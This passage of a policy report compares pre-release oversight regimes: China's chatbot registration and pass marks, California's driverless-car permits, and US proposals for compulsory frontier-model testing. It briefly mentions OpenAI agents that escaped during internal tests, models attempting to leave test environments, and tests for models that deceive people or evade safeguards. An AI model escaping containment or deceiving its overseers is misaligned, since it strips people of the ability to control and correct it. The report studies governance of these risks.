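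Self-assessment is a reasonable starting point for frontier models, since developers know them best and the AI Office could not test them all. Its credibility depends on occasional official tests that a company can't predict, and the Commission has not yet announced one. Self-assessment is harder to defend for high-risk systems. Nobody outside the company has to examine a typical hiring tool before sale, and a rejected applicant will seldom know enough to complain.

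### Are the rules too heavy?

Many companies make the opposite complaint. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European companies in particular.

The complaint about burden is not very convincing for frontier models. The Commission says the safety chapter concerns only a "small number" of developers, and these can afford to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Before the Act applied, most of them had already promised to do similar tests. They can also use one set of documents in several jurisdictions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, draws on both the Code and California's SB 53. The burden could spread to smaller companies as training gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises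 the compute threshold.

The complaint is stronger for high-risk systems, whose developers include small firms with no legal department. Without finished standards, such a firm would have had to guess what "accuracy" or "human oversight" required of its product, and then sign a declaration that it complied. Postponing the rules spared small firms this problem but left the people these systems judge with less protection, because until December 2027 an employer in the EU can buy a hiring tool that nobody has assessed under the Act.

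## China: registration with a pass mark

China sets a pass mark for services such as chatbots and image generators, unlike the EU AI Act, which makes developers test their models but sets no pass mark. Before a company offers such a service to the Chinese public, it must test the service against a national standard and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, and the first risks on the list are political.

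### Which services must register

The duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English version from AGORA, 2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could shape what people think or move them to act together. An earlier draft covered every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The narrower wording has probably made little difference, because ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found that it generally covers all public-facing products.

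Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing. It does not mention official approval, but in practice a company needs it, so the system is a form of licensing. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security called filing an entry procedure, according to *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

### From self-test to public listing

A company first tests its service against the national standard, or hires a testing firm to do it. It then applies to the CAC's provincial office. The company must submit its own assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, among other documents, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology firm.

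Officials also test the model themselves, often in several rounds. ChinaTalk contrasts this with China's older algorithm register, where registration is largely a formality. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, the provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC, and the service appears on the public register only after the CAC gives final approval.

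Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that the process takes three to six months. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the city's average to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)).

A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a lighter registration with the provincial office. It still has to assess its own service, and the Ministry of Public Security warned companies not to treat the underlying model's registration as a substitute.

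After launch, an app must display the name and registration number of the model it uses. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service to break the law, and keep records. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, inspectors can suspend the service. The national standard adds that providers should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update.

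### The pass marks

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these figures:

| Test | Smallest allowed question bank | Smallest allowed sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
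| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% requirement is in the body of the standard, while the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix of reference methods. The standard's catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), formally classes the whole standard as a recommendation. But one of its stated purposes is to support registration, so a company that ignored the figures would have little reason to expect approval.

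Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions from its main bank. Human reviewers find at least one of the 31 risks in 70 of the model's answers, and an automated check finds them in 85. The model passes this test because its scores, 93% and 91.5%, are both above the required 90%. The company then asks 300 questions that the model must refuse. It refuses 288 of them, or 96%, and passes again. The company also asks 300 questions that the model must not refuse. It refuses 18 of them, or 6%, and fails the assessment because the limit is 15.

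A sample of 1,000 is large enough to identify a model well below the pass mark, but not to reliably separate models close to it. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would still have about a one in six chance of scoring 90% or more on a single random sample. A company that tested several times before applying could submit its best result, although officials might get a different one in their own tests.

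An average can also hide a concentrated weakness. The bank needs only 50 questions out of 2,000 on each political or discrimination risk, or about 25 in a sample of 1,000. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question on four of these risks and still score 90%, if it made no other mistakes. The score isn't adjusted for severity either, so an insult about someone's age counts as much as incitement to terrorism.

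### What the questions cover

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine more concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or health. The remaining fourteen cover commercial wrongs (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Each of the first seventeen needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others 20.

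The questions that a model must not refuse cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* explains that the regulator introduced the 5% limit so that chatbots would not avoid politics altogether. To pass, a model has to answer most of these questions without changing the subject, and its answers must avoid the political risks on the main list.

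The 31 risks do not include helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An answer that encouraged a terrorist attack would count as a failure, but this does not test the model's capabilities. Developers must check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and watch for attacks by users. These checks protect the service from hackers but do not measure how much the model could help them.

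The standard's 2025 version therefore left out the dangers that Western frameworks focus on. In July 2026 work began on a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, 高 reported on the technology site ITBear. It is still unclear whether that standard will include tests of hacking or biology. That same month, the British and American institutes measured the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking ability, which the Chinese pass marks do not cover.

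After inspecting registered models and services in 2026, China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, concluded that most operators still put their resources into making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable controls over what happened to the models' outputs and data. Some had bought security equipment and never used it, or written rules that nobody followed. The ministry advised that registration "is not proof of safety".

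### How many services pass, and how many fail

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps had completed the lighter registration, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). The registered services include DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025)). Foreign companies also use the system. In November 2026 Apple's AI service completed a filing that extended it to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

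The CAC's notice does not give the number of applications that the agency refused or that companies withdrew, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test stops many unsafe services or whether nearly every applicant passes after enough attempts.

More is public about enforcement after launch. In July 2026 the regulator reported the first results of a campaign against abuses of AI. It had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. The number of products is more than six times the number of entries on both registers, so most of the products had probably never been registered. The digest's summary doesn't break the product figure down into warnings, corrections and removals.

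### What a numeric pass mark gains and loses

Because the pass mark is published, a developer can build the question banks, run the test and fix its model in private, so it knows roughly where it stands before it applies. OpenAI had no such guide when it waited for the US government to clear GPT-5.6. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud even helped draft the Chinese standard. A numeric test is also quick to repeat, which helps a regulator that registered 133 services in two months. The consequence of failure is clear too, because a service that fails can't lawfully launch.

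The pass marks limit how many answers may be unacceptable, but the result is only partly predictable because officials still decide whether an answer harms the national image. Before the current standard, companies were preparing far more than its minimum of 2,000 questions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2024 that the regulator wanted companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer (Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*).

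Companies also have an incentive to train their models for a known test. Specialised agencies now help them pass, according to a later *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Ben's Bites' *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. Its instructions require monthly updates to the question banks, but don't otherwise require new questions for the final assessment. A model could learn to handle familiar questions without becoming any safer on unfamiliar ones. Officials' own tests are more informative than the company's score if they use questions the company has never seen.

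### Approval as leverage over speech

The most serious objection to the system is that a government that must approve every public chatbot can decide what chatbots say about the government. The fear in the United States is that officials might secretly favour their friends, whereas China's published test openly includes political control. About half of the questions that companies prepared for their chatbots to refuse in 2024 concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

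*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test that put questions in simplified Chinese to three Chinese chatbots, using accounts set to New York. All three kept to Beijing's official positions, and they repeated the government's wording when the questions touched on the legitimacy of one-party rule or on the current leadership. Chinese internet companies must also censor political content under other laws, so registration can't be the only cause. But registration lets the state check a chatbot's answers before anyone uses it, and a company with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong incentive to make those answers acceptable.

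The controls also apply to users. Under the rules that the *Journal* described in 2024, a service had to cut off anyone who asked improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day. The current standard lets each provider set the number but requires it to announce its rule to users.

Chinese officials present the system as a way to develop AI while keeping it under control. The 2023 measures call for "equal emphasis on development and security" and for tolerant, cautious regulation. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院, argues that the industry can grow sustainably only if developers build safety in as they go. The growth of the register gives this argument some support, since compulsory approval has not stopped companies from launching hundreds of services a year.

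Parts of the test would also be uncontroversial elsewhere, such as those that check whether a chatbot avoids ethnic discrimination, protects personal information and gives accurate medical advice. A government could copy the published numbers and the official retest without copying the political questions. It would still have to decide who judges whether an answer is acceptable. In China, officials make that judgment, and many of the questions are about their own government.

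### What the rule leaves out

Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for months without registering. OpenAI's escaped agents did their damage during internal tests, and the measures would not cover a similar accident in a Chinese laboratory. Under separate ethics rules for some research, institutions review their own work and experts also examine high-risk cases, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

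The exemption also leaves a gap for open models. The measures regulate services, so a company that runs a public chatbot in China on downloaded weights has to register the chatbot. They do not separately require developers to test weights before posting them online. People abroad can then run the model without registering it in China, and can retrain it to remove the refusals that a registered version needed to pass.

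## Driverless cars in California: permits that depend on performance in use

A company needs California's permission at each step from its first road test of a driverless car to its first paid ride. The state has no pass mark, unlike China's regulator, which checks chatbots against one, mostly before launch. California keeps collecting evidence after it grants a permit, and it can restrict or withdraw the permit if the cars perform badly. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, Google's sister company, from running driverless cars on freeways.

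### Four steps to a paid ride

Two agencies share the work. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test and operate driverless cars on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may charge passengers. The DMV tightened its rules in April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For an ordinary car, the steps are now:

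| Step | Agency | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, a safety case, trained test drivers and $5 million of insurance or similar cover |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, records of crashes and system failures, a safety case, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | DMV | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, records of crashes and stuck cars, and a safety case |
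| Charging passengers | CPUC | A DMV permit and a passenger safety plan |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Here the use is driving under defined conditions, such as certain areas, road types, speeds and weather. The company must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside those conditions. It must also name the conditions the cars can't handle reliably. The DMV's examples include construction zones.

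Companies themselves certify much of what the permits require. The US government does not approve car models before sale. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls later. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant to repeat that declaration to the state or show that NHTSA has exempted its vehicles. The federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, so meeting them is little evidence of how well the software drives. For the software, the company certifies that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. It signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury, which makes a false statement riskier than one in an AI company's voluntary framework.

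The DMV reviews the evidence, can consult outside experts, and must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out.

Waiting for approval from the second agency, the CPUC, can add months. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo, including San Diego, and CBS News reported that the company hoped to welcome riders there in mid-2026. Waymo sent the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan in January 2026 (*Advice Letter 0004*), and the CPUC approved it on August 14, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

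According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test self-driving cars with a driver and six have permits to test them without one. Only three have ever received a permit to deploy cars with no human driver.

The required test miles are too few to show that a car is safer than a human driver. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, a car three times as dangerous would have 12, or an average of 0.6 in 50,000 miles. It would have about a 55% chance of driving those 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a 30% chance of driving the full 100,000 miles without one. Testing on this scale can catch a car that fails often, but to compare a car's safety with a person's, the DMV needs data from many more miles, which is available only after launch.

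### What companies report after launch

A deployment permit has no expiry date. The DMV relies on a flow of reports to decide whether a company should keep it:

| Event | When the company must tell the DMV |
|---|---|
| A crash that NHTSA requires it to report | By NHTSA's deadline, with the full federal report |
| A safety defect that NHTSA requires it to report, which usually leads to a recall | The same day it tells NHTSA |
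| A car stuck in a traffic lane until a person moves it | In a report every three months |
| Miles driven | In a report every three months |
| A police notice that a car broke a traffic law | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent |

If NHTSA ever dropped its own crash-reporting order, companies would still have to send California the same reports.

During testing, companies report some events monthly, including hard braking on faster roads. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Such events can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

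California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements", times when the self-driving mode switched off or the test driver took over. These counts were hard to interpret because a cautious driver might take over often even if the car drove well. The California DMV says it adopted a narrower measure, failures that affect driving, partly to avoid receiving many reports of routine events. Companies now have more room to decide what counts as a failure, but the DMV's testing rules don't let them leave one out just because a simulation suggests it would have ended harmlessly.

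The rules still leave two gaps. First, if a deployed car drives into a closed lane without hitting anything or getting stuck, the incident may not appear in any routine report unless a police officer issues a notice. The DMV can ask the company about it, but only if someone has noticed it. Second, a company needs new approval to add a road type, an area or a vehicle model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, but the list of changes that need approval does not include a new version of the driving software. After a few years, a fleet could be running software quite different from the version the DMV reviewed.

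### Cruise and the missing footage

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over made the accident much worse, but it is usually the right response to a fault, which is why the DMV asks companies how their cars would do it.

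Cruise met state officials the next day. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention that the car then moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Staff who knew about the dragging did not tell the officials.

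On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver. Two days later it halted driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

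The DMV was justified in suspending Cruise for misrepresentation even if Cruise didn't intend to deceive it, because the DMV depends on companies for most of its evidence. The current rules help by letting the DMV demand video and sensor data after a crash. But they require every car to keep a recording of only the 30 seconds before a collision, and Cruise's worst failure came after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage, but requiring companies to record and keep it would be safer.

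### Waymo loses the freeways

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo made corrections and in June recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop this from happening again. In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back traffic.

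KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV judged Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV's order, which took effect on November 11, restricts Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can therefore apparently still test on freeways with a person at the wheel. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

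Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, although the order covered only California. This was the company's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The halt affected five operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The wider pause made sense because a software fault in Burlingame could easily recur in Phoenix.

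Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix by November 30 (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). If an open recall concerns the driving system, the DMV may immediately suspend the permit for the affected cars.

A company can challenge an immediate restriction. If it asks for a hearing within five days, the DMV must hold one within 21 days, but the restriction stays in effect until then.

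### A good average and a dangerous fault

The order came while Waymo had strong evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo chose the comparison, and a different estimate of human crashes would change the figure. But only a very large error would erase the gap, and outsiders can check much of the crash data because companies have to report it.

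The construction-zone incidents do not contradict this result. Waymo says that they caused no collisions or injuries, so they would add nothing to a count of injury crashes. Even if such a fault did start hurting people, the average would barely move. Take the same illustrative rate of four injury crashes per million miles:

human drivers: 270 × 4 = 1,080 injury crashes

Waymo, with 82% fewer: about 194

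Waymo, with 10 more in construction zones: about 204, or 81% fewer

Ten crashes into road crews would be a serious failure but would lower Waymo's advantage by only one percentage point. The average also combines very different roads, and most of the miles probably come from city streets because Waymo offered freeway rides in only five areas. 270 million miles is too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be involved in only about three over that distance.

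Cars in a fleet can also make the same mistake because they run the same software. If Waymo's software misreads a row of traffic cones, every car that runs it may do the same, as three did near Burlingame, whereas a human driver may well read the cones correctly even if the previous driver didn't.

A reasonable argument against the order is that the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Whether it would depends on how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways, which the overall figure does not establish. The people most at risk were also construction workers, who do not benefit from a passenger's faster trip.

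A regulator should use both kinds of evidence, for different decisions. Given Waymo's average record, taking its cars off every street would have been hard to justify. The repeated failure on freeways, after a recall meant to fix it, was a good reason to bar its cars from them without waiting for someone to be hurt. The DMV did roughly this, and in mid-November Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

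### What would work for general-purpose models

The DMV could act so precisely because a driverless car has a defined task. Officials can ban it from freeways and still allow it on city streets. A general-purpose model may write code, give medical advice and find software flaws for the same customer. A regulator could restrict a single function, much as OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers, but this would be harder to enforce than a freeway ban because users can disguise forbidden requests.

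Choosing a human baseline is also harder for a model than for a car. Human drivers and driverless cars can be compared by crashes per mile, and something similar might work for a narrow product, such as one that reads X-rays. For help with a cyberattack, the draft jailbreak scale instead uses other available tools as the baseline, and that baseline keeps rising.

Harm from AI models is harder to count than harm from cars. A crash leaves damaged cars and often a police report, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan a crime has reason to hide it, and the developer may never find out. For the rarest and worst harms, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused has the same record as a safe one. AI developers could report near misses, such as a model's attempts to leave a test environment, as car companies report hard braking.

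Having a known operator is the easiest feature of California's system to reproduce for AI, at least for closed models. Waymo runs its own fleet and could take every car off the freeways. Anthropic similarly runs its models on servers it controls, and took Fable 5 offline within hours. A regulator could therefore give such a developer a permit that the regulator can later narrow, publish the conditions for lifting a restriction, and offer a quick hearing. It could not do this with an open model once people have downloaded the weights.

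## Proposals to make testing before release compulsory

No American law requires an outsider to test a general-purpose AI model before its release, although California requires a permit before a driverless car can carry passengers. In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies all called for some form of official oversight, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared each plan to an existing body. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members of Congress were also writing bills. The proposals differ most on whether anyone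 could stop a release, and on what grounds.

### Hassabis: voluntary tests that later become a condition of sale

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body that the US government would oversee and AI companies would mostly fund. FINRA is similar in that the brokerage industry pays for it and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis argued that the new body would need a lot of money to attract leading researchers and run large tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

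The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

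Companies would help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own tests later and keep them secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. He also wants it to update the tests, perhaps every three months. He suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis's plan does not specify who would decide that the tests were ready to become compulsory, what result would count as a pass, or how a developer could appeal. Setting a pass mark would be difficult because every frontier-class model has high scores by definition. A pass would have to depend largely on how well the safeguards hold up, and he gives no standard for that.

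Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) called the proposal politically astute because an arm's-length body that starts as voluntary might suit an administration that rejects licensing. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he was getting "very positive" signals from officials and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

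### OpenAI: a compulsory test that can't stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposes making testing compulsory by law but leaving the release decision to the developer. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation of their abilities, safeguards and remaining risks before public release. CAISI could recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could then release the model even if it had rejected the recommendations. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

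Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through the blueprint line by line in a commentary with the same title. She described the proposed evaluation as closer to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule than to a gate. Her main objection is to the deadline, which would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose that five developers each released a covered model every two months, and CAISI could finish 20 evaluations a year on time:

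models submitted: 5 × 6 = 30 a year

models released without a finished evaluation: 30 − 20 = 10

A third of the models would be released without a completed evaluation, and a developer could improve its chances of being among them by submitting a model at the same time as its rivals. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems a better default, provided the law caps the extension. Without a cap, an understaffed agency could block a model by never finishing the evaluation.

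Another, less noticed part of the blueprint would stop federal agencies from using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised evaluation, and from buying products that relied on such models for sensitive work. This would give developers a commercial reason to have their models evaluated, even though a bad result would not by itself bar a model from government use.

OpenAI's position did not change much after officials limited its GPT-5.6 launch. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in July that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems. He wrote that this could help prevent harm, rather than leaving the public to rely mainly on accountability afterwards. If a test can't block a release, it prevents harm only when its findings persuade the developer or alarm its customers.

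### Anthropic: several ways to block a model

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publishing test results was no longer enough and that the government should have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments.

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator, with no financial interest in the developer, would examine the models and publish its own review. To stop companies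 from choosing the most lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

A government agency could then act in four situations:

- the developer or evaluator has not completed and published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

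The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic lists optional checks that lawmakers could place on this power, including requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy, limiting it to the four listed grounds, and giving developers quick access to a judge.

Anthropic's proposal is less strict than the comparison with aircraft certification suggests. A regulator must approve an aircraft before it enters service, whereas Anthropic's agency would act only after it had identified a violation. Lawmakers could also limit the agency to the four grounds, which would protect companies from a hostile or careless official but prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the danger. If the developer and the evaluator then both missed a threat, the agency would have nothing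 to enforce, even if its own scientists had noticed it.

### The FRONTIER Act: short emergency orders

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June.

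The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a bill whose requirements increase with a company's size. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report on its risk assessments by the time of release. Large developers would also have to follow a public framework that met federal minimum requirements, and undergo yearly audits like those Illinois will require. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

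That test sounds sensible, but the result could depend almost entirely on a guess. Take a model that might contribute to an attack killing a million people. One verifier puts the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000, and another at 1 in a million:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 expected death a year

No record of past attacks could show which estimate was right, and the model's medical benefits might outweigh the risk under one estimate but not the other.

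If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to federal court. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million a day.

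To restrict Fable 5 under the bill, the Secretary would have had to point to an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The published evidence about Amazon's bypass did not come close to showing such a risk.

The summary describes no order that could stop a release if a verifier found the risk unacceptable but not imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise says that officials would see a lot but could act only on very large threats. The bill would give officials more information, because developers would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, which California's law does not require.

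| Design | Who tests | What counts as passing | Who could block a release | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not specified | The body, once a pass becomes compulsory | Not specified |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | No pass mark | Nobody | None needed, since CAISI can't refuse |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | Complete reports, a proper evaluation and no finding of significant catastrophic risk | A government agency, or a court at its request | Fast judicial review |
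| FRONTIER Act | The developer, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | A hearing, then federal court |

### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed none of these proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and lists no later action.

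Representative Ted Lieu and his co-sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Covered developers would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users' access. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The thresholds for reporting an incident, which include 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, are lower than those in the FRONTIER Act. Unlike testing before release, a kill switch applies after a model is released or while it is in internal use.

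An older bill comes closest to making testing a condition of release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they took part. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

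Other senators were negotiating a separate bill that month. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

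Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though a guardrail can mean anything from a published report to a ban. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump still opposed regulation and that Congress had no consensus. When a new Congress convenes in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. The record in the states suggests that modest bills have the best chance. CSIS found that state bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, while the strictest ones failed.

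### Britain puts international principles first

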